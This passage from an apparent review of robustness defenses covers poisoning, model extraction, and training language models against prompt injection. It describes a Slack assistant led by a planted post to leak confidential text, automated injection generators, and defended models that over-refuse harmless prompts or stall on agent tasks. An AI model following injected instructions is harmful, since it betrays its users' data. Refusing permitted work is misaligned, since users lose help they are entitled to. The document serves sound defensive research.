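On clean training data, step 2 would have brought the average down to −0.02, and the classifier would have learned to ignore the weak features. Tao and colleagues proved that the best robust linear classifier for the poisoned data is the same one ordinary training aims for. The developer has to raise the training limit to 0.06 to make the classifier ignore the weak features. For any data, training at twice the poisoner's limit is enough to protect against attacks of the original size.

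On CIFAR-10, the poisoning cut the defended network's robust accuracy from 47.0% to 35.4% but raised its clean accuracy from 82.2% to 88.1%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would think training had gone unusually well. Raising the training limit from 8/255 to 14/255 restored robust accuracy to 48.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 80.0%.

The poisoning weakens the defense but does not make it worse than no defense, because normally trained networks had 0% accuracy under attack with or without the poisoning. Its effect shrinks as the attacker controls less of the training data. The defended networks' accuracy under a 20-step attack was 37.6% with every image poisoned, 47.0% with 60% poisoned, and 50.6% with 20% poisoned, the same as with no poisoning.

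Adversarial training strongly protects against a different kind of poisoning, meant to ruin a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the same study, the most damaging method of this kind cut a normally trained network's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 8.6%. The adversarially trained network still reached 77.4%, about five points less than when trained on clean data.

### Copying a defended model

Companies often let customers query a model without giving them its parameters. In a model extraction attack, a customer sends many inputs, records the answers, and trains a new model to reproduce them. The attacker gets a working copy without paying for the original data and development, and can also use it as a surrogate for transfer attacks.

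*Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) compared attackers' copies of image classifiers that had been trained with and without adversarial training. Copies of the defended models were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of the undefended ones and agreed with their originals up to 1.2 times as often, and making them took less than three quarters as many queries. These are the largest reported differences, so the typical effect may be smaller. Copies of the defended models also inherited some resistance to adversarial examples, even though the attacker had not done any adversarial training.

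Khaled and colleagues point out that adversarial training changes the probabilities a model returns, and the attacker learns from those probabilities. One possible reason the copies are better is that a defended model's probabilities change more smoothly from one input to the next, so each answer gives the attacker more information about nearby inputs.

### Predicting side effects

Developers could more easily avoid such problems if they could predict them from a common cause. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defenses against one risk affect others and proposed two causes, overfitting and memorisation. A model overfits when it does much better on training data than on new data. It memorises a record when its answer for that record depends on having seen it in training.

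Membership inference fits this proposal best. Song and colleagues measured the wider gap between seen and unseen images and the stronger influence of individual records, and the survey cites a second study that also found adversarial training increased the risk. The evidence on model copying is less consistent. Duddu and colleagues cite two studies of how adversarial training affects copying and list one as an exception to the other's result. They also argue that overfitted models are harder to copy well because they give the copier poorer labels. Adversarial training tends to increase overfitting, so by that argument it should lead to worse copies, but Khaled and colleagues found the opposite.

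Even for membership inference, the survey's list of contributing factors doesn't predict whether adversarial training will raise or lower the risk. Adversarial training makes a model respond more differently to seen and unseen records and requires more model capacity, both of which help the attacker. But it also moves training records further from the decision boundary and favours features that stay reliable when the data change, both of which the survey associates with a lower risk. Only Song and colleagues' measurements show that the factors raising the risk outweighed those lowering it in their models. The framework is therefore more useful for choosing which combinations of defense and attack to test than as a substitute for testing them.

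## Language models trained to resist hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads for its user, such as emails, web pages and documents, to make the model act against the user's wishes. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration against the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel that had no other members. When a colleague later asked the assistant to find a confidential message in a private channel, the assistant also retrieved the attacker's post and followed the instruction. Its answer contained a link that would send the confidential text to the attacker if the colleague clicked it.

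An injection can be worded innocently. A request to forward a file, for example, is normal when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a web page, so the model has to track where each instruction came from. It should ignore the hidden instruction and carry on with the user's task. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user asks for something harmful and tries to get around the model's refusal, and the model should still refuse.

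### How defense training works

To train a model against injections, developers take an ordinary request with some data and insert an unrelated instruction into the data. For example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data name the dish but also contain a question about the history of yoga. StruQ, an early defense of this kind, trains the model to give the recipe. SecAlign also trains it away from answering the inserted question. Write $g(y)$ for how much likelier training has made an answer $y$, on a logarithmic scale:

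$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

SecAlign then minimises this loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input with the injection, $y_w$ is the answer to the user and $y_l$ is the answer to the injection. The probabilities $\pi_\theta$ come from the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more likely, and $y_l$ less likely, than in the original model.

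StruQ's training resembles adversarial training, but *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that StruQ's training injections come from templates or are written by hand, whereas adversarial training searches for the changes that raise the loss most. Template injections are very similar, so a model can do well in training by learning what they look like.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a shortcut. SecAlign always placed the inserted instruction at the end of the data, and a large Llama model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. When the model was tested as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email and file search, the last instruction was sometimes the user's own request, and the model returned an empty answer. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, it completed 15.5% of the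 tasks, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. Training with about half of the inserted instructions at the start of the data raised completion to 84.5%. Inserted instructions hijacked the first defended model in 0% of AgentDojo tests and the second in 1.9%, but the first model's lower rate may partly reflect how often it did nothing.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. An undefended Llama-3 refused the second question 4% of the time. The StruQ version refused it 90% of the time and the SecAlign version 34%, though both rarely refused the first. With Mistral, another open model, refusals of the second question rose from 2.3% to 62.2% with StruQ and 89.6% with SecAlign. These refusals partly reflect the defended models' training, in which injections looked like an unrelated second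 question.

The evidence on suspicious words is weaker. On 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, the undefended Llama-3 refused 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. The corresponding Mistral models refused 3, 17 and 0. Li and colleagues' headline increase of up to 50 points comes from a separate filter program, LakeraGuard, which flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing suspicious words. Removing those words lowered the second rate only to 47.7%, so most of the gap must come from other differences between the two groups.

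A model that relies on such cues will probably refuse harmless text that contains them and miss attacks that don't. Only missed attacks could make it more vulnerable, and these experiments did not test for them because they used only harmless prompts.

### Evidence that defended models refuse fewer attacks

Li and Zhao (2026) report both kinds of failure in *The Autonomy Tax*. They tested defended and undefended models on 97 agent tasks from AgentDojo and on 350 selected prompts, of which 289 were attacks and 61 were harmless technical texts that mentioned security. The attacks included requests with a misleading pretext, encoded requests, and attempts to override earlier instructions.

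| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused | Agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 82.7% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 79.6% | 0.6% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 68.0% | 0.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 12.8% | 0% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% | 14.4% |
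| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% | 1.0% |

Four of the five defended models refused fewer attacks than their undefended versions. The fifth, the StruQ version of Mistral, refused 5.2 points more. Li and Zhao conclude that defense training can reduce security and make models refuse harmless text. The first two Llama results show some of the largest apparent harms in any of the experiments on defended models, but most of that apparent harm may come from the choice of prompts.

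### How the choice of prompts affects the result

Li and Zhao selected the 289 attacks after running six models on 1,000 prompts. They chose 160 because undefended models had refused them and defended models had complied, and the other 129 because those attacks had got past several defended models. Neither criterion selected for attacks that a defended model had refused and an undefended one had carried out.

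Selecting attacks this way can make two equally good models look very different. Suppose each model refuses 80% of 1,000 attacks, and their mistakes are independent. The first model will refuse about 160 attacks that the second carries out, and the second will refuse about 160 that the first carries out. If only the first group is kept, the measured refusal rates will be 100% for the first model and 0% for the second.

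The SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B refuses 162 fewer attacks than the undefended model, almost exactly the number of attacks selected for showing such a loss. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the selection drew on several models. If every defended model had failed on every selected attack, their refusal rates would all be zero. The selected prompts show that some attacks work on a defended model and not on an undefended one, but we can't infer from these figures how defense training changes refusals on attacks in general. Li and Zhao acknowledge this in their appendix, describing the set as a way to find out what kinds of failure occur rather than how often.

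The result for Meta's version seems to come from a different test. Its false refusal rates of 0.6% and 0.2% are impossible with 61 harmless prompts, since a single refusal would be 1.6%. They fit a test that Li and Zhao describe elsewhere, with 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, in which Meta-SecAlign also refused 68.0% of the attacks. If the undefended model faced the same 500 attacks, it refused about 58 more of them, far too many to be due to chance. This is the study's best evidence of harm, although the loss is much smaller than the other two.

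### Refusing an instruction or ignoring it

Refusal is the wrong measure of a defense against prompt injection. SecAlign is meant to keep the model answering the user even under attack. If a model summarises an email correctly and ignores an instruction hidden in it, the defense has worked, but under Li and Zhao's measure, this would count as a failure to refuse.

Many of Li and Zhao's attacks don't have a legitimate task around them, though. If a user asks for something harmful under the pretext of writing a novel, the model should refuse. In another example, the user claims to be testing a system and asks for an account to be deleted. The undefended model declines because it can't confirm the claim, while the StruQ version deletes the account. Such requests are closer to jailbreaks than to injections, and the SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign papers both exclude malicious users from what they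 claim to defend against. A fall in refusals here wouldn't refute those claims, but it could still mean that training against one attack had weakened the model against another.

Meta-SecAlign is trained to trust the user's message and distrust a separate part of the input reserved for outside data, so its result depends on where the attack appears. Li and Zhao measured the 68.0% with the attacks in the user's message. When they put the attacks in the untrusted part, the model refused 79.6% of them, the same as the undefended model's reported rate, but it also refused 3.6% of harmless prompts.

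Li and Zhao object that developers can't put attacks in the untrusted part without first detecting them. That is true of attacks typed by a malicious user, but an agent can mark every email and web page as untrusted based on its source, without judging its contents. Some material may be hard to classify this way, such as a file the user uploads but someone else wrote.

### Would other fine-tuning have done the same?

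Models learn to refuse during training, and any further training might weaken that behavior. To separate this effect from the defense's, Li and Zhao would have needed to train a control model for as long on similar requests without injections, but they didn't. If the control had lost as many refusals, the cause would be retraining in general, not learning to resist injections. The loss would matter just as much to anyone deploying the defended model, but developers could look for a remedy in the training data without giving up the defense.

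A Meta-SecAlign experiment suggests that such details can matter a lot. The developers kept the injections the same and changed only the source of the model answers used in training. The defended model completed 84.5% of AgentDojo tasks when trained on answers the model itself had written before the defense training, but only 15.5% when trained on answers from an older model. The experiment measured task completion, not refusals of harmful requests, so it makes the alternative explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

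Li and Zhao's training data may also differ from the original SecAlign data. In their example of a training pair, the preferred response refuses to follow instructions in a file, whereas in the original it carries out the user's task. Training on refusals could explain why their SecAlign models so often declined to use tools.

### Losses on ordinary tasks

The defended models often failed on the first step of an agent task, before any tool had returned data. The undefended Llama-3-8B produced a valid action on that step 96.9% of the time. The SecAlign version did so 52.6% of the time and otherwise refused. The StruQ version did so only 22.7% of the time, mostly because its output was malformed. Li and Zhao describe such failures as unrecoverable, but the StruQ version still completed 80.4% of the tasks, so it usually recovered. The SecAlign version of Mistral rarely did, completing 1.0% of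 the tasks and running out of steps on the other 99%.

The completion rates look too high. For every model, completed tasks and tasks that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so no task was recorded as ending with a wrong answer. Li and Zhao may have counted any task that the model declared finished. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that even the newer Llama-3.1-8B solved only 40.2% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks without a defense. Li and Zhao also added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs, so their tasks weren't entirely ordinary.

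Meta-SecAlign's effect on performance varies with the test. Li and Zhao found almost no loss, but they compared it with Llama-3-8B, which is not quite the model it was built on. He et al. compared it with the correct base model and found that completion fell from 40.2% to 29.9%. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), the defended and undefended models each completed just 2 of 40 tasks. Neither was hijacked in that test, but this is weak evidence of security because the agents could barely use their tools.

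### The same defenses scored by hijackings

Other studies measure whether the model carries out the injected instruction, which these defenses are meant to prevent. By that measure, defense training helps a great deal. The table combines results from *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025), the Meta-SecAlign developers, and He and colleagues. SecOPD, a newer defense, trains a model to act as it would without the injection.

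| Model and defense | Attack | Hijacked, undefended | Hijacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | Optimised with gradients | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | Optimised with gradients | 94.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Meta-SecAlign | InjecAgent, a set of fixed injections | 53.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | Average of five fixed attacks | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | Search adapted to each task | 17.5% | 12.5% |
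| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | Search adapted to each task | 70.0% | 30.0% |

The first two rows cover the base model and types of defense for which Li and Zhao reported the largest losses. The defenses help less when an attacker can keep rewriting the injection. For Meta-SecAlign, this kind of attack hijacked 7 of 40 tasks without the defense and 5 with it. That difference could easily be chance, but it does not suggest that the defense does harm.

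Some defenses that leave the model unchanged made it easier to hijack in particular tests. One of them, a prompt called Reminder, raised the success rate of InjecAgent's injections on Llama-3-8B from 29.6% to 42.2%. But it lowered the success rate of most other attacks in the same comparison, and on a second model it raised InjecAgent's only from 33.0% to 34.3%. Reminder probably made Llama-3-8B more vulnerable to InjecAgent's injections, but the effect doesn't seem to be general.

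He and colleagues found smaller increases on Llama-3.1-8B. With a filter called PromptGuard, one attack hijacked 66 of 420 tasks, up from 54 without the filter. With DataSentinel, which uses a test prompt to detect injections, another attack hijacked 52, up from 39. Differences this small could be due to chance, especially since the study tried many combinations of defense and attack. Both defenses reduced the average number of hijacked tasks across five attacks, though DataSentinel did so only slightly.

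### A larger collection of attacks and a weaker defense

In their main experiment, published in November 2026, He and colleagues tested whether developers get a better defense by training on more successful attacks. They used two programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which learn by trial and error to write injections. Each program attacked an undefended Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

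They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 new tasks with three attacks that neither copy had seen. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B and with a second training method. The two methods were reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and supervised training, in which it imitates actions recorded when no injection was present. The last column of the table gives results for He and colleagues' own program.

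| Tasks hijacked, out of 40 | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defense in three of the four setups, but only the first difference is large, at 20 percentage points. Even that is less than two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. The two Llama collections were nearly the same size, with 1,671 and 1,783 injections, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Qwen3-4B was the only model with a much larger collection from one program, and the two training methods gave opposite results for it.

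Part of the gap between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks may reflect a difference in ability. The copy with 11 also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 54.6% compared with 60.8%, and an agent that gives up more often is harder to hijack.

The experiment compares two defended models and doesn't show that either was worse than no defense. He and colleagues picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B on every one. The figures therefore come from a stress test on known weak spots and don't estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

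As a partial baseline for Llama-3.1-8B, the stronger of the two adaptive searches hijacked the undefended model 7 times on the same 40 tasks. After reinforcement learning on either collection, the most successful of the three attacks hijacked it 10 or 11 times. The comparison gives only the highest of the three rates for each trained model, so it is unclear which attack was the most successful. If it was the same search, training may have made the model more vulnerable to that search. But it may have been the third attack, which imitates the formatting of a conversation and hijacked the undefended model on 30.5% of a larger set of 420 tasks.

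### Many copies of the same attack

He and colleagues suggest that the larger collection mostly contained more copies of a few tricks. An attack program is rewarded whenever an injection works, so once it finds a good trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can reuse it everywhere. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that their program met this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, advises customers to ask how many attacks were really different when a vendor advertises tests against thousands of successful ones.

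To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They converted the descriptions into lists of numbers and looked for a small set of basic strategies that could be combined to reproduce them. Another language model rated how fully the known strategies explained a new attack, and they rescaled its ratings to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score on unseen attacks levelled off at about 0.2, while PISmith's stopped rising early in training and sometimes fell.

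PIPETTE's attack program uses the same score as a reward:

$$r = s\,(1 - E)$$

$s$ is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails, and $E$ is how fully the known strategies explain the injection. A working injection that repeats a known strategy has an $E$ near 1 and gets almost nothing extra, even if its wording is new. The program updates its list of strategies as it runs, so each new strategy soon gets little extra too. Its score on unseen attacks reached about 0.6 on Qwen3-4B.

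PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, and gave the strongest defense in all four setups. This fits the view that the problem was repetition rather than the number of attacks. He and colleagues don't claim that repetition was the only cause, and they haven't checked the language model's scores against human judgment.

The full method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the data contain instructions and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% without a defense. He and colleagues also ran the stronger adaptive search on three other models before and after the full training. The search hijacked between 7 and 37 of the 40 tasks before training and between 1 and 4 afterwards. But PIPETTE collects all its training attacks from the undefended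 model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only once the defense is in place.

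## Whether training and testing on many attacks solves the problem

He and colleagues got a better defense for language models by training on more varied attacks. Researchers have tried a similar remedy on image classifiers since at least 2019, and their results suggest that some of the harm in earlier experiments was avoidable. If one network can learn to resist two attacks at once, an earlier network's weakness to the second attack came from its training and was not inherent in the images. But networks trained on a few attacks still fail against many others, and the training takes a lot of computation and somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images.

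### Training on two attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two strategies. Both create an adversarial example of every perturbation type for each training image. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them, while the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. For perturbation types $S_1, \dots, S_n$, the two losses for an image are:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(x+\delta, y), \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \max_{i}\, \max_{\delta \in S_i} L(x+\delta, y)$$

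The second corresponds to worst-case accuracy, which the table reports.

| Worst-case accuracy | CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotations with shifts | MNIST, L-infinity and rotations with shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Trained on the other type only | 53.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% | 82.9% |
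| "Max" | 61.1% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Ceiling without a tradeoff | 66.2% | 71.0% | about 91% |

The ceiling is the lower of the two specialised networks' scores. A single network could reach it by matching both scores, provided that it also classified correctly under the easier attack every image it classified correctly under the harder one.

Engstrom and colleagues found that training a network on noise made it much easier to fool with shifts, which is the clearest case of a defense making a model more vulnerable to a deliberate attack. In the MNIST column, the "max" network kept 89.6% accuracy against noise and 85.6% against rotations with shifts. The weakness was therefore not inherent in the digits, whereas on Tramèr and Boneh's invented data no classifier can resist both attacks well.

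On CIFAR-10, both "max" networks fall about five points short of the ceiling. They are weaker than specialists would be, but much stronger than an undefended network. Part of the shortfall seems to come from training. Rotated CIFAR-10 images have black corners, so a simple program could send those images to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on noise. This program would average about 77% accuracy over the two attacks, compared with 73.0% for the "avg" network. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the network may not have learned this solution because of a limit of adversarial training.

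Both strategies reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the conflict appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. If so, training on more attacks could also make membership inference easier, since it exploits differences in how a model responds to training images and new ones. Tramèr and Boneh didn't test this.

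Training on many attacks worked worst on MNIST with L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together. Worst-case accuracy was only about 50%, while the weakest of the three models trained against a single type of change kept about 72% against that type. Gradient masking made some of the training examples less effective, so this result isn't good evidence that robustness to one type must reduce robustness to another.

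### Attacks that combine two changes

An attacker can also blend perturbation types, for example by using half the permitted noise and half the permitted rotation. Blending two kinds of additive noise gains nothing against a linear classifier. If one kind can lower the score by at most $a$ and the other by at most $b$, a blend with a share $\beta$ of the first lowers it by at most

$$\beta a + (1-\beta)\, b \;\leq\; \max(a, b)$$

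This argument fails for rotations because rotating an image moves its features to pixels with different weights, which changes how much damage the noise can do. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, against certain linear classifiers, an attack that blends noise with rotations and shifts is stronger than one that uses only one or the other.

Their "max" networks behaved much as the theory predicts. Blending L-infinity and L1 noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Blending L-infinity noise with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Developers who trained and tested on both attacks separately would still have overestimated the networks' robustness. These results don't show that the defense did harm, because noise alone already reduces the undefended networks' accuracy to 0%.

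### What later methods gained

The compute needed for "avg" and "max" rises in proportion to the number of perturbation types. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), adversarial fine-tuning on a single type takes ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, because it runs ten attack steps on every image. Covering three types in the same way would take roughly thirty times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

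Later methods were designed to reduce the compute this training needs or make it more effective. Maini, Wong and Kolter's MSD (2020) runs a single attack that computes a step in each norm and uses the one that raises the loss most. Croce and Hein's E-AT (2022) picks L1 or L-infinity at random and skips L2, because mixtures of L1 and L-infinity changes cover most L2 changes. Jiang and Singh's *RAMP* (2024) penalises differences between a network's outputs when the same image carries L1 or L-infinity noise. It also mixes in some of the updates from ordinary training to protect clean accuracy.

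Jiang and Singh compare these methods on CIFAR-10, using a small network and limits of 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. These limits are mostly larger than Tramèr and Boneh's, so the scores are lower.

| Method | Clean accuracy | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| "Max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
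| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

RAMP's lead over "max" is 0.6 points, about as much as the scores vary between training runs, so it could be chance. The methods that do best against L-infinity noise do worst against L1, so there is still a tradeoff among defended networks. All the methods are also at least ten points less accurate on clean inputs than ordinary networks, which reach about 95% on this dataset.

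Larger networks and more data helped more. Jiang and Singh started from a large network that other researchers had defended using extra training data, and reached 53.3% worst-case and 90.6% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, their best network had 29.1% worst-case and 66.0% clean accuracy. With E-AT, the same network had 23.4% worst-case and 68.4% clean accuracy.

Progress in 2026 has been modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) chooses among several specialised subnetworks for each image. Its worst-case accuracy over the three norms is 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, compared with 15.21% and 35.84% for MSD. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 is 73.58%. *S2O* (2026) adds to RAMP a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports record worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two other sets of limits, where RAMP alone had reached 59.1% and 37.1% when trained from scratch. *Towards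 One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* considers larger models and combinations of models that need too much computation for practical use.

Resistance to these three norms doesn't guarantee resistance to other changes. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine attack types, including colour shifts and warping, at 20 sizes each. As on ImageNet-UA, a score of 100 means a model does as well as one trained on the attack itself. The best average score was 67.8, but every model scored 3.3 or lower on the attack that harmed it most, and did worse there than random guessing. Spatial changes such as warping were generally the hardest to resist.

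They also tracked networks during adversarial training. As it continued, the average score rose but the score on the worst attack fell, because the networks became more vulnerable to elastic warping while improving against the other types. A developer who tracked only the average would have kept training. But the benchmark included no undefended models, so this doesn't show that the networks became more vulnerable than undefended ones.

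### Adding attacks one at a time

Developers may learn about an attack only after deploying a model, and retraining it on the new attack alone can undo earlier protection. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 noise, then retrained it on three other attacks in turn.

| Accuracy after each stage | L2 | Small warps | L-infinity | Colour changes |
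|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| Retrained on warps | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| Retrained on L-infinity | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| Retrained on colour changes | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

Retraining on warps cut accuracy against L-infinity noise from 28.4% to 6.1%, although the network hadn't yet trained on that noise. Clean accuracy fell by ten points, which explains less than half of that drop. Someone who installs the retrained network as an update gets a model that is easier to attack with L-infinity noise than the one it replaces, though not necessarily easier to attack than an undefended one.

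By the last stage, worst-case accuracy over the four attacks was 2.5%. Applying the "max" strategy to all known attacks at every stage raised it to 36.0%, so most of the forgetting was avoidable.

Penalizing changes in the network's output when an image changes also helped. Adding this penalty to the original L2 training raised accuracy against warps from 2.1% to 48.2%, although the network had never seen a warped image. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points, but training took twice as long. The final network, trained with this penalty and attacks chosen at random from all those known so far, had a worst-case accuracy of 34.9% after 27 hours of training in total. Training from scratch with "max" gave 37.4% but took 61 hours. The faster method had higher clean accuracy, 87.6% compared with 84.3%, but training from scratch worked better on two other datasets.

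In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of training to 21 attacks. They first fine-tuned an L-infinity-trained network on one attack at a time. Training on L1, L2 or L-infinity noise improved robustness to most of the other attacks, such as fog and blur, but training on most of those attacks lowered robustness to the three kinds of noise.

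Their method then chooses one attack for each training step, favouring those that have recently reduced the loss, including on other attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. It took about 2,400 seconds, compared with 47,000 for "avg", which reached 51.5%. It is faster mainly because it uses one attack per step, since choosing attacks at random with fixed probabilities reached 51.4% in the same time. These figures are averages, so accuracy against some attacks could have fallen. As Wang and colleagues added more attack types to the training, average accuracy rose but accuracy against the three kinds of noise fell slightly.

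### A test that could detect harm

These studies mostly compare defended networks with one another, so they couldn't show whether any attack works better against a defended network than an undefended one. The usual testing advice doesn't require that comparison either. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with rotations, shifts, weather effects and random noise when a defense is claimed to improve robustness in general. If a defense is claimed only to resist L-infinity noise, researchers could follow the advice without testing how it affects vulnerability to shifts.

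The guidelines recommend attacking a similar but undefended model, mainly to confirm that the attack works. Evaluators can also use that model as a baseline to check whether the defense does harm, as Croce and colleagues did for run-time defenses. The following test combines the guidelines with lessons from the experiments.

| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Train or run the same network with and without the defense | Differences in design or training data that look like effects of the defense |
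| Run gradient-based, gradient-free and transfer attacks on both networks | Gradient masking that makes one network look safer |
| Tune an adaptive attack to each network separately | An attack that suits one network better than the other |
| Double the number of attack steps and check that the result stays the same | A search that stopped too early |
| Include several norms, rotations, shifts, fog and contrast changes | A new weakness outside the perturbation types used in training |
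| Use a range of sizes, including some that leave the undefended network well above 0% | A loss hidden because both networks score near zero |
| Report every attack, as well as worst-case accuracy, on the same images | A gain against one attack that hides a loss against another |

Several nearly identical attacks don't count as a varied set, because they tend to fail for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues also describe ways to check whether an attack works. For example, an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so if a network still scores above chance at that size, the attack is faulty. They warn that passing every item on their checklist doesn't prove an evaluation is sound.

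One way to cover all sizes is to find the smallest change that fools the network on each image, $d(x)$, and plot the share of images that survive changes up to each size $\varepsilon$:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of test images with } d(x) > \varepsilon}{\text{number of test images}}$$

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend such curves and use the smallest change that any of their attacks finds for each image. They found that defenses' rankings depend heavily on the size limit chosen. When they moved away from the standard L2 limit on CIFAR-10, 17 defenses changed rank by at least five places.

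Plotting the undefended network's curve too would show harm at any size of change where the defended network's curve is lower. The curves start at accuracy on unaltered inputs, so a small gap throughout may reflect mistakes the defended network makes even without an attack, but a gap that widens as the changes grow suggests a new weakness. Scionis and colleagues also propose a single score that combines all sizes, which is useful for ranking defenses but could hide a loss that occurs only at small sizes.

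The test also needs enough images to distinguish a real loss from chance. If a defense causes errors on 8% of attacked images and corrects errors on another 3%, the net loss of 5 percentage points is nearly five standard errors with 1,000 images, but about 1.5 with 100.

Such tests take a lot of computation. *MultiRobustBench* reports 2,880 evaluations of 16 models on the small images of CIFAR-10, and says that large networks and ImageNet would take a very long time to evaluate. A developer with less computing power could start with random and exhaustive searches over rotations and shifts, which need no gradients, and with ordinary distortions such as fog. These simple tests would have revealed several of the largest losses in the earlier experiments.

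### Evidence from deployed systems

Engstrom, Weng, Awad and their colleagues all measured the added weaknesses in experiments, which don't show whether a defense against adversarial examples has ever let a real attacker into a deployed system. *Auto-ART* audited the methods of nine works on adversarial robustness and found no field studies of production incidents, no randomised trials of deployed systems and no studies of how practitioners interpret robustness reports. The sample is small, but seven of the nine works were laboratory experiments or benchmarks, which can't show how often real attackers exploit a defense.

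Such a case would be hard to recognise if it happened. A company normally runs only the defended model, so when an attack succeeds, it doesn't learn whether the undefended model would have resisted. A successful attack may also look like an ordinary mistake, and if a filter lets through an altered image, the operator may never find out. A company that does investigate has reasons not to publish details of a weakness that others could exploit.

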